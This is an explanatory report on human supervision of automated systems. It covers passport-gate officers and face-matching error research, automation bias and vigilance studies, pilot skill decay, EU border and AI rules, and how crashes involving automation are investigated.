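
Border officers do two main jobs at a bank of passport gates. Some watch the gates on screens, and others sit at nearby desks and deal with the travellers the gates reject. Only the officers at the desks regularly study a face and decide whether it matches the passport.

### Watching the gates and handling rejections

*A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024) describes both jobs in detail. Neal was Britain's chief inspector of borders, and his team watched the gates at Heathrow Terminal 4, Luton and Stansted in May 2023. Border Force, which checks passports in Britain, then had 293 gates at 21 British ports.

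The monitoring officer watches the gates on one or two screens. Border Force recommends doing this for no more than 30 minutes at a time, and never for more than an hour. Officers at all three airports said they regularly worked longer than an hour, and at Stansted inspectors saw officers do it for an hour and 45 minutes. Luton had at most two monitoring officers for 15 gates, five of which they couldn't see directly from their desks.

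If one officer watches ten gates and each handles a traveller every 20 seconds, somebody passes every two seconds. That is too fast to compare each face with its photograph, so the officer is more likely to notice a fault or odd behaviour than an impostor. When a gate's exit doors stuck open at Stansted, a monitoring officer noticed immediately, left the desk, stopped the passenger and checked that the system had cleared them. Under the guidance, officers should not leave their station, but inspectors concluded that the officer had prevented a possible breach of the border.

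When a gate wrongly accepts someone, that person normally passes through without seeing an officer. In Britain, however, a third, roving officer walks along the queue looking for children at risk and anyone else who needs a closer check. One of these officers found a passport with pages missing, although its holder was eligible to use the gates. Border Force recommends at least two roving officers where more than ten gates are open. The inspectors never saw more than one, even with 30 gates open at Stansted, and staff there said that sometimes there was none.

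The referrals officer interviews the travellers the gates have rejected. Many of these rejections are for reasons unrelated to face matching. At Luton and Stansted, many of the people referred were EU citizens whose old, unsuccessful applications to stay in Britain were still on government computers, even though some had since been granted permission. The desks have face-matching equipment to help detect impostors, but the inspectors never saw anyone use it. Most of the referrals officers had no radio. At Heathrow, one had to leave the desk to deal with an alert, and a manager took eight minutes to arrive.

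Local managers couldn't tell how many travellers had failed the face check. An older system had given them the reasons for rejections, but its replacement gave only the numbers of arrivals and referrals. Neal concluded that border protection was "neither effective nor efficient". He based this on short visits to three airports, which can't show how many impostors got through.

### How well people match unfamiliar faces

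Matching a stranger to a passport photograph is harder than people tend to assume from their ability to recognise friends in poor photographs. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 30 officers at the Sydney passport office. Each officer compared about 27 student volunteers, in person, with photographs on a laptop, half of which showed somebody else. The officers rejected 6 percent of the valid photographs and accepted 14 percent of the false ones.

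The task was easier than real border work in some ways. The photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers chose each "impostor" from about 17 students of the same sex, whereas a criminal can look for a much closer double. But the officers had ten seconds per photograph and couldn't ask questions.

Two years later, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs, some of them from passports and driving licences. Together, the two groups failed to recognise 29 percent of the pairs that showed the same person, and the officers were not significantly better than the students overall. On a standard test, officers scored 79 percent and the general population 81 percent. Length of service made no difference, perhaps because officers rarely find out whether they were right. Some officers made no mistakes and others scored below 70 percent, so White and colleagues suggested selecting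 staff for their ability to match faces.

These people issued passports and did not work at a border. Other researchers found that German passport officers did better than novices, although those with longer service did worse.

Searching a gallery of photographs is even harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, passport officers reviewed lists of possible matches that software had picked from real passport photographs. They made mistakes on about half of the lists and did no better than untrained students, even though they checked an average of 60 such lists a day at work.

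Most of these experiments also contain far too many impostors to be realistic. People who rarely see a mismatch become more inclined to say "same". In a 2014 study by Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger, participants missed about 25 percent of the mismatches when half of the pairs showed different people, and nearly 50 percent when only 10 percent of the pairs did. These figures are from the summary in Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*.

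Some specialists are much better. In a 2018 study, Jonathon Phillips and colleagues gave 20 difficult pairs of photographs to 57 forensic face examiners, 31 students and several other groups. Each person's score was the chance that they rated a random matching pair higher than a random mismatched one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The median was 0.93 for the examiners and 0.68 for the students. The best of four algorithms scored 0.96. But the examiners had three months and could use their usual tools, while an officer with a queue has perhaps a minute.

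### Does the machine's verdict influence the officer?

A referrals officer may know that the gate has just failed to match the traveller's face. Experiments suggest that such information changes what people see.

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) asked people whether pairs of faces matched, and labelled each pair with a verdict from an invented computer system. The labels were right for 60 percent of the pairs, wrong for 20 percent and "unresolved" for the rest. People were more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even when the researchers had told them to ignore it. The unresolved pairs are most like the cases a passport gate can't decide. Participants accepted 74 to 88 percent of the matches among them but detected only 40 to 69 percent of the mismatches, depending on the experiment. They were generally even less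 accurate when they had to correct a wrong label.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers rated how similar two faces were. An earlier verdict influenced them equally whether they believed it came from a person or a machine. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that the verdict had more influence when the faces were masked, which makes the task harder. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) found that people also rely more on the algorithm under time pressure.

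Some of these studies used made-up computer verdicts, which were wrong far more often than a modern matcher's would be. Mueller and colleagues used a real matcher that was right about all 160 pairs in their test, 16 of which were mismatches. They told their participants, 110 people from London, that it had been more than 99.9 percent accurate on similar tests. The participants judged each pair first on their own and then again with the computer's answer. The answer helped, but nobody got every pair right, even though they could have by copying it.

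How the researchers presented the computer's answer also mattered. One group saw only "match" or "mismatch", and the other saw the similarity score. Both groups were equally good at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to say "same", so they missed more mismatches. They were also just as confident when the computer's result was borderline as when it was clear. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing officers the score. Their participants were online volunteers, and the researchers called for a test with police and border staff.

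### When are two judgements better than one?

Phillips and colleagues got their best result by combining an examiner's rating with the best algorithm's. The median score for these combinations was a perfect 1, higher than for two examiners together. The algorithm dated from 2017 and the test had only 20 pairs of faces, but the principle of combining human and algorithm ratings doesn't depend on the particular algorithm.

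Averaging works because errors partly cancel out. If two judges rate faces on the same scale, with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the typical error of their average is:

½ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Averaging the judgments of two equally good judges, each with a typical error of 1, reduces the error to 0.71 if their errors are uncorrelated and to 0.87 if the correlation is 0.5. In Mueller and colleagues' study, the average human ratings of matching pairs had a correlation of about 0.5 with the machine's scores, so people and software tend to find the same faces difficult. If one judge's typical error is 1, the other's is 3, and the errors are independent, the average has an error of 1.58, which is worse than the better judge alone.

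A person and a face recognition algorithm together do better than either alone when both are accurate, they make different mistakes, and each judges before seeing the other's answer. Forensic examiners meet these conditions better than ordinary officers do. Combining the two answers with a formula that gives more weight to the better judge can also help. In earlier experiments that Mueller and colleagues reviewed, most people did better with help from a highly accurate algorithm, but the average pair did far worse than the algorithm alone because people overturned so many of its correct decisions.

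A passport gate doesn't average anything. The officer sees only the people it has rejected and can overrule it. If the gate wrongly accepts an impostor with probability m, and the officer wrongly accepts a rejected impostor with probability a, the impostor's chance of getting in is:

m + (1 − m) × a

At the EU's limit for false matches, m is 0.05 percent. If a is 14 percent, the Sydney officers' error rate, the total is about 14 percent. The officer would then let in nearly every impostor who succeeded, so a better matcher would hardly change the total. If the officer missed half of the impostors, as people did when mismatches were rare, the total would be about 50 percent.

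These figures are probably too pessimistic about real officers, who can question a traveller, examine the passport and take fingerprints if the traveller is registered. But the experiments were too easy in one respect. If only about one rejected traveller in 2,000 is an impostor, as in the earlier example of an airport's gates, impostors are 200 times rarer than in Papesh and Goldinger's harder test. An officer would also suspect about 120 genuine travellers for each impostor at the Sydney error rate. After so many false alarms, the officer would have good reason to doubt the gate's next rejection.

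Genuine travellers whom the gate wrongly rejects still need an officer to let them through. There is only weak evidence that having the officer compare faces adds much security. Better photographs would help both travellers and security, because the gate would reject fewer genuine travellers and the officer would have more time for each person.

### When all the gates stop

Gates at different airports can fail together if they depend on the same network. On 7 May 2024, gates across Britain stopped working. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders, said engineers had detected a network fault at 7:44 p.m. and the gates were working again shortly after midnight. It found no sign of a cyberattack and said the fault had not compromised border security. Officers checked passports by hand, and some passengers waited for hours.

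Airports install gates partly so that fewer officers can handle more passengers, which means there may be too few officers or desks when every gate is out of use. Smaller failures also take up officers' time. At Stansted, Neal's inspectors counted four outages in two hours, the longest of which affected five gates for about 15 minutes. The monitoring officers had to log the faults and try to restart the gates.

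### Suspending Europe's biometric checks

The EU's new border database, the EES, has created a longer-lasting version of the same problem. Airports and airlines reported delays and missed flights as soon as it began full operation in April 2026. The European Commission said registering a traveller took only 70 seconds on average when the system was working at full capacity, according to A4E's *Entry Exit System disruptions on first day of full operations* (2026), a statement by European airlines and airports.

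Both can be right, because queues are very sensitive to processing time. Twelve desks can handle about 617 people an hour if each traveller takes 70 seconds, but only 309 if each takes twice as long. If 500 people arrive every hour, no lasting queue forms at the faster rate. At the slower rate, more than 380 people are waiting after two hours, and the last of them will wait another 75 minutes. Brussels Airport said that processing times for arriving visa passengers had become two to three times longer during its morning peak (The Brussels Times, *Brussels Airport to get extra passport checkpoints to reduce waiting times*). It planned to increase its staffed desks for arrivals from 12 to 20 in December. Some travellers who used to go through the gates now also have to queue for a desk.

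Countries can relieve the pressure with a partial suspension, in which officers still record each traveller's entry but don't collect fingerprints or a facial image. The Connexion's *EES* explains that after April, countries could do this at a particular crossing for up to six hours at a time and had to report their reasons to the EU. The option was due to end in July, with a possible extension to September. Macdonald's *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (2026) reports that some authorities switched off the biometric part when it was overwhelmed.

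Suspending biometrics shortens the queue but weakens the check. The officer has to compare the face with the passport by eye, a task on which the Sydney officers made many mistakes. The system also loses the ability to expose a traveller with two identities, which it used in Romania. Because suspensions happen when a crossing is busy, an impostor could improve their chances of getting through by arriving then.

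Airports and airlines considered this drawback acceptable. In July, the airport association ACI EUROPE asked in its *Open Letter to President of The European Commission* for the right to suspend the EES completely whenever passenger numbers exceeded a border post's capacity, at least until the end of August. It also wanted a permanent procedure for suspensions in exceptional circumstances. According to Biometric Update's *IATA urges EU to extend biometric border flexibility amid EES delays*, the airline association IATA called partial suspension a "safety valve" and wanted to keep it until there were enough staff, reliable equipment and working kiosks.

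The European Commission rejected calls to suspend the Entry/Exit System (EES) and offered countries more support, according to EMN Belgium's *European Commission rejects calls to suspend the Entry/Exit System*. By then the EES had recorded more than 110 million entries and exits since April, and authorities had refused entry to about 44,500 people. On 1 September, a spokesperson said the system had "broadly worked well" over the summer. The refusals are only weak evidence of that, because officers also refused people entry before the EES.

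The option to suspend biometric checks officially expired on 6 September. Biometric Update's *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* reported that at least nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, had informal approval to keep using it. The European Commission declined to comment. At Dover, the Eurotunnel terminal and London St Pancras, the French authorities' technology was still not working, and Greece seemed to be exempting British travellers unofficially (LBC, *Fears of renewed queues for travellers*). So whether a visitor's face and fingerprints were checked depended partly on where and when they crossed.

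The queues continued into the autumn. Airports and airlines reported waits that regularly exceeded two hours and sometimes reached five (IamExpat, *EU border delays hit 5 hours as ETIAS scam sites spread*). In late November, a group representing more than 80 tourism organisations asked the EU to allow suspensions again, blaming staff shortages and unreliable equipment (Rzeczpospolita, *Europa wciąż niegotowa na EES*). In December, the travel industry still called the waits "unacceptable" (Cudahy, 2026, *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*). These organisations lose money when passengers queue and are little harmed by weaker checks, but Brussels Airport's figures suggest the delays were real.

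### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties, short of a ban, on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Ordinary passport gates, which compare one traveller's face with one passport photograph, appear to be largely exempt. The act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Its separate entry for border control covers systems that detect, recognise or identify people, but excludes the verification of travel documents.

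Searching a gallery of faces at a border appears to be high-risk, because its purpose is to identify someone. The same camera could therefore fall under different rules depending on whether the software compares a face with one passport or with a watchlist.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the act's list, including border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Under the 2024 text, AI components of large EU databases such as the EES have until the end of 2030 to comply if they are in service before August 2027.

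Once the duties apply, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and overrule it. The act requires that they be made aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt border control from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate. Two officers might also make the same mistake if both see the computer's result first, as the experiments on labels suggest.

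### A traveller's right to a human decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the EU's border rules, only a competent authority can refuse someone entry. It must give reasons, and the traveller can appeal. A gate that stays shut therefore only sends the traveller to an officer, who has to decide whether to refuse entry.

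The officer's involvement must be more than a formality. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the person needs the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a computed credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an officer who always followed the machine might not satisfy the right to a human decision, but the court has not ruled on passport gates.

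The AI Act doesn't apply to gates at British airports. Britain loosened its own rules on automated decisions in 2025, but people can still ask for human intervention in a significant decision that a machine made alone. This right helps travellers whom a gate wrongly rejects, but it does little for the owner of a stolen passport when the gate accepts the thief, because the owner may never learn of the decision.

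## Why do people supervise reliable machines badly, and what helps?

The officer watching a row of passport gates, the pilot in cruise flight and the driver using Autopilot all have to notice a rare fault and then deal with it. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War. The best-known account of why people do it badly is a paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge.

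### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. It describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer couldn't automate, which may be an odd collection of tasks that nobody planned for. Mostly they have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

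Monitoring is hard because people can't watch for rare events for much more than half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody then has to notice if an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down readings without taking them in. Also, if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person supervising it can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

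Taking over requires skills that the automation gives operators no chance to practise. An operator who is out of practice overshoots when moving a plant to a new setting, has to correct, and may not know whether the plant or their own clumsiness is to blame. Operators also forget knowledge they don't use. When they take over, they need to know what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

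She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. She also reported a concern that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills they had learned in years of manual work, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

Much of this was reasoning and not experiment. Researchers had already tested the claim about monitoring, and have since tested some of the others.

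### Watching for something rare

In 1943, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why radar operators on aircraft were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). He built a plain white clock face with a single pointer that moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two. The observer had to report each jump. There were 12 jumps in 20 minutes, according to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. The longest sessions lasted two hours.

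The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then declined more slowly. In later studies with other tasks, at least half of the loss typically came in the first 15 minutes.

A half-hour break restored performance completely. In another version, a telephone message after an hour encouraged observers to try harder, and they improved sharply. But warning them to be especially alert at a certain time had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University in Canada, treats the telephone call as a useful interruption and reports that feedback on performance also helped.

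Psychologists still disagree about what declines. One possibility is that people become worse at telling signals from everything else, and another is that they become more reluctant to report a signal when unsure. A standard measure separates the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real signals a person reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of other events they wrongly report. The function z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose an observer starts with a hit rate of 84 percent and a false alarm rate of 16 percent, which gives a d′ of 2. An hour later the rates are 69 and 7 percent. The observer now misses about twice as many signals, but d′ is still about 2, so they can tell signals from other events as well as before and have only become more cautious about reporting them.

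Looking away can produce a similar pattern. If the same observer looked away half of the time, the original rates would halve to 42 and 8 percent, and the formula would give 1.2, as if the observer's eyesight had got worse. Hemmerich and colleagues describe recent analyses that link the decline consistently to greater caution and lapses of attention, and less consistently to reduced sensitivity. The cause matters because a camera can detect an operator looking away but not one who is reluctant to raise a false alarm.

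### When the machine is usually right

Unlike Mackworth's observers, the participants in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) had a machine to rely on. Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

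The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught malfunctions very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

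This complicates Bainbridge's argument, because these participants could monitor well but neglected to do so when they had other tasks. That is a fairly sensible way for a busy person to divide their attention. It also suggests that giving supervisors extra duties to prevent boredom could make their monitoring worse.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that experts become complacent too and that simple practice doesn't cure it. People who use imperfect decision aids also tend to miss problems the aid doesn't flag and to follow its incorrect advice. The review found that neither training nor instructions prevented these errors.

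The main weakness of this research is that the experiments differ from real work. The common vigilance tests that Hemmerich and colleagues list are all simple laboratory tasks, such as detecting an odd tone or a slightly longer line. Faults are also far more frequent in experiments than on an airliner. It is therefore uncertain how large the decline would be in someone supervising ships or robotaxis from an office.

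### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether unused skills decay. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator and removed the automation in stages.

The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (the crossbars that show a pilot where to steer) switched off. During the arrival they missed 8 percent of their assigned speeds with everything automated and 15 to 23 percent when flying by hand, though that difference could be due to chance. They did worse in the busy climb after an abandoned landing, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

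The pilots' thinking skills had suffered more. When they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the approach if they couldn't see the runway, and three descended below the minimum height. Almost all could still work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

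The researchers then introduced instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally identify them. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot remarked on the problem, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned height. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, as can happen when ice blocks the probes, 15 of the 16 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

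About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time when they flew on autopilot and 7 percent when they flew with neither autopilot nor flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills tend to last once learned well, but cognitive skills require a person to stop and think.

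The study therefore supports part of Bainbridge's argument, but it had only 16 volunteers and didn't test them before their years with automation. It can't show that either automation or mind-wandering caused the errors. The copilot was also told not to point out mistakes, so a real crew might have done better. All 16 pilots had learned to fly by hand, so the study didn't test Bainbridge's worry about a later generation without that background. Casner and colleagues warned that their results might not hold if airlines reduced early training.

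### Four failures with different remedies

Supervisors can fail in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Failure | Example | Remedies that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Uber's test operator in Tempe was looking down | Attention monitoring, shorter watches |
| Looking without noticing | The Royal Majesty's officers plotted false positions for more than a day | An independent source to compare, feedback |
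| Misreading the mode | HMNZS Manawanui's officers didn't realise the ship was on autopilot | Clearer displays, fewer modes |
| Noticing without the skill or time to act | Air France 447's copilots knew something was wrong but couldn't regain control | Practice, earlier warnings, an automatic fallback |

Limiting how long people watch at a time has good experimental support as a remedy for not looking, and it needs no new technology. Border Force advises officers to watch the passport gates for at most 30 minutes at a time, which fits Mackworth's results well, but officers often exceed this limit.

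The evidence that attention monitoring helps is weaker. Many drivers in the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA studied had satisfied Tesla's checks. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They soon learned to respond before the reminders escalated, but the researchers cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the drivers were watching the road more carefully.

Giving people some of the work back can help them notice faults. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy ran a similar simulation but gave the automated monitoring task back to some participants for ten minutes in the middle. When the automation resumed, those participants caught more of its failures than people who had never taken over. Pilots can do something similar by flying part of a trip by hand, but remote assistants for robotaxis can do so only if the company also lets them drive.

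Manual practice also preserves a skill, provided pilots practice that particular skill. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. The researchers thought this probably wasn't enough to keep pilots good at reading their instruments, because the flight director's crossbars spare them much of that reading. Navigation and diagnosis need separate and more frequent practice, some of which pilots could do on an ordinary computer.

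Simulator training for rare failures has had mixed results. In Casner's study, the seven pilots who said their airline at least sometimes made them practise with puzzling instruments did no better than the others, perhaps because they had rehearsed the same few failures each time. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues compared two groups of ten pilots. The group that had practised problems in an unpredictable order and in varied forms coped better with a surprise afterwards. The groups were small, but the result fits Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies, since nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of.

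Displays that show a machine's next action or a confidence rating can make some failures less likely and others more likely. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Tove Helldin and colleagues showed some drivers a confidence rating for the automated car's driving. Those drivers took over faster when they needed to, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. The faster takeovers are worth the extra time looking away if the display is reliable, but not if it can show high confidence when the car is making a mistake. Bainbridge doubted that operators would keep watching any display if the machine hardly ever failed.

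If a machine alerts people when it needs help, nobody has to watch it constantly. This avoids the decline in attention, but only for problems the machine can detect. An automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. In 1985, an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power, and the autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust. The tired crew didn't realise how close the autopilot was to its limits. The aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the captain regained control. Because compensation can hide faults, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to warn people about unusual movements as well as outright failures.

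There is a simple formula for how many machines one person can serve, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed for robots in 2003:

number of machines = (time a machine can run alone / time it needs from the person) + 1

If each robotaxi runs for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, one assistant could in theory handle 21 cars. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the cars request help one at a time and that the assistant understands each new scene instantly. During the San Francisco power cut, the cars requested help at the same time.

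The formula also doesn't account for faults that nobody reports. The National Academies describe an experiment in which people watched three displays at once and their performance began to decline from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout. Both results support limiting how much one person watches, but neither gives a limit that a regulator could use for ships or cars.

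### Can required oversight do harm?

If these remedies are limited, laws requiring people to oversee machines may achieve little. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that such laws can make matters worse. He studied 41 policies on software that governments use for decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

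He argues first that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice, and they are often wrong when they overrule the software. Police in London treated a face recognition system's matches as correct about three times as often as they really were. American judges have often overruled recommendations to release people, which increased the number detained.

A safeguard that doesn't work can still make a bad system look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, acknowledged that risk scores were imperfect but allowed judges to use them in sentencing because judges remained free to disagree with them. An agency can then feel justified in buying flawed software because an employee is supposed to catch its mistakes, and that employee may be blamed for the ones that get through.

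The Boeing 737 MAX closely fits Green's argument, though he didn't write about aircraft. Boeing let MCAS rely on one sensor because it counted on pilots to correct the system quickly. Counting on a human safeguard that didn't work in practice directly weakened the design.

### When people do rescue machines

Yet people do recover from machine failures, as did the captain of Qantas 72 and the crew who landed the Lion Air aircraft safely the evening before it crashed. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat human variability as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without it. The paper does not count such recoveries, which would be difficult because a driver who brakes in time seldom has anything to report.

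Green cites an exception from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where software scores reports of child neglect. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of its errors. When a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They had the details of the call and the family's records, so they could tell when a score made no sense.

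Access to independent information is one of the main differences between the rescues and the failures. The Qantas captain could compare his instruments with a standby set and look out of the window. The Royal Majesty's officers checked their position against another from the same faulty source. In passport control, pairs of faces and photographs that are hard for the software to match may also be hard for the officer who checks them.

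The rescuers also faced a fault they couldn't overlook and had enough time to deal with it. A violent dive is more obvious than a ship drifting slowly off course. The Lion Air crew that landed safely had a third pilot to help them think. The rescuers had also practised the actions they needed, and their controls still worked. On Ethiopian Airlines 302, the pilots used the right switches but could no longer turn the trim wheel.

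Green's evidence comes mostly from settings that lack these conditions. A judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released, and so has little chance to improve. Green's conclusion is too broad because it doesn't fit a pilot facing an obvious fault, but it applies well to a remote assistant looking at a blurred picture or a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour.

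His proposed remedy is useful in both cases. He wants an agency to publish evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. In these sectors, much of that evidence could come from deliberate tests. Airport security already runs similar tests, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of bags and then shows the screener whether they missed one. This measures performance and provides the feedback that helped Mackworth's observers.

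A border agency could test its officers by sending staff through the gates with other people's passports. The officers would have to catch 59 out of 59 impostors to show with 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than one in 20. A similar test of pilots has to take place in a simulator, where they expect something to go wrong, so they will probably do better than on an ordinary night flight.

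## Who investigates when these systems fail, and who is held responsible?

How much anyone learns from a failure depends heavily on who has the evidence. When an airliner crashes, a government agency takes the flight recorders and works out what happened, but the company that runs a driverless car usually holds the recordings of a crash and writes the first report itself.

### Aviation: investigators who don't assign blame

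Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes the country where an accident happens responsible for investigating it. The home countries of the manufacturer and the airline may send representatives. If an aircraft crashes in international waters, the country that registered it leads the investigation, which is why France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, investigated Air France 447.

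The agency that investigates an aviation accident must be independent of the aviation regulator, and its only purpose is to prevent further accidents. US law bars anyone from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence in a claim for damages. People may tell an investigator more if the report can't help someone sue them. The protection is incomplete, because prosecutors can run their own inquiry.

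Flight recorders let investigators rely less on people's memory and honesty. One recorder stores at least 25 hours of instrument readings and control movements, and another stores cockpit sound. Air France 447's recorders lay on the seabed for almost two years. Until a search team recovered them, investigators knew from the aircraft's automatic messages that its airspeed readings had disagreed, but they didn't know how the pilots had responded.

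Confidential reporting covers mistakes that didn't cause an accident. In the United States, pilots send these reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The reports can reveal a hazard before anyone dies, but because they are voluntary, their number can't show how often a mistake happens.

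Investigators can only recommend changes, but a regulator can require them by issuing an airworthiness directive, as EASA did for the A320 in November 2025. An airline can't legally fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. Independent investigators can also disagree. The NTSB published its objections to Ethiopia's report on the second 737 MAX crash because the Ethiopian investigators had not attached them to it.

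### At sea: the flag state decides

Shipping has a similar no-blame system under the casualty investigation code, which IMO made mandatory in 2010. The flag state must ensure that every "very serious" casualty is investigated, meaning one that kills someone, destroys the ship or severely damages the environment. Under that definition, the code would not require an investigation of the Royal Majesty grounding today. The NTSB investigated it because the Panama-registered ship ran aground off Massachusetts.

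Relying on the flag state is the system's main weakness. Shipowners choose where to register and pay the registry for it, so some flag states have little money or motivation for a thorough investigation. Countries with an interest in the accident can agree that one of them should lead instead of the flag state. Naval ships are outside the system, so the New Zealand Defence Force investigated the loss of its own ship, although its published findings were critical.

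Large ships carry a voyage data recorder, which stores radar images, bridge conversations and steering orders. The MASS Code also includes data logging. If a ship registered in one country sinks off a second while an operator controls it from a third, investigators will need evidence from the operations centre as well as the wreck. The casualty code should still apply, because the International Maritime Organization designed the MASS Code to supplement its existing rules, but the casualty code was written for ships with the crew aboard.

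### On roads: reports that companies write

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so it also covers crashes in which the system handed control back just before impact.

A company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For systems at level 3 and above, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing, and the company must report most lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Penalties can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

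These rules are looser than the earlier ones. Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes (Mayer Brown, 2025), and then had to file updates at fixed intervals. They now update a report only when they have new information, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The 2025 amendment also ended most duplicate reports and the monthly reports companies filed when they had nothing to report. The order runs until April 2028. Mondaq reported that NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule.

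The public crash data has large gaps. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep secret the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the conditions its system was designed for), and the description of the crash. Outsiders need these details to judge what went wrong. Many makers of level 2 cars also learn of a crash only if the owner tells them, so a company whose cars transmit detailed data can look worse than one whose cars don't, simply by reporting more crashes.

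The order covers only physical impacts, so it required no report when Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Austin without hitting anyone. The school district counted those incidents.

If a carmaker finds a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and offer a free remedy. If NHTSA suspects a defect that the company hasn't admitted, it can open a preliminary evaluation, upgrade this to an engineering analysis and eventually order a recall. Companies usually recall the cars before NHTSA orders them to. An overnight software update counts as a recall if it fixes a safety defect, but the company is the first to judge whether it does. In 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it hadn't filed a recall when it sent out an update to help Autopilot detect emergency lights.

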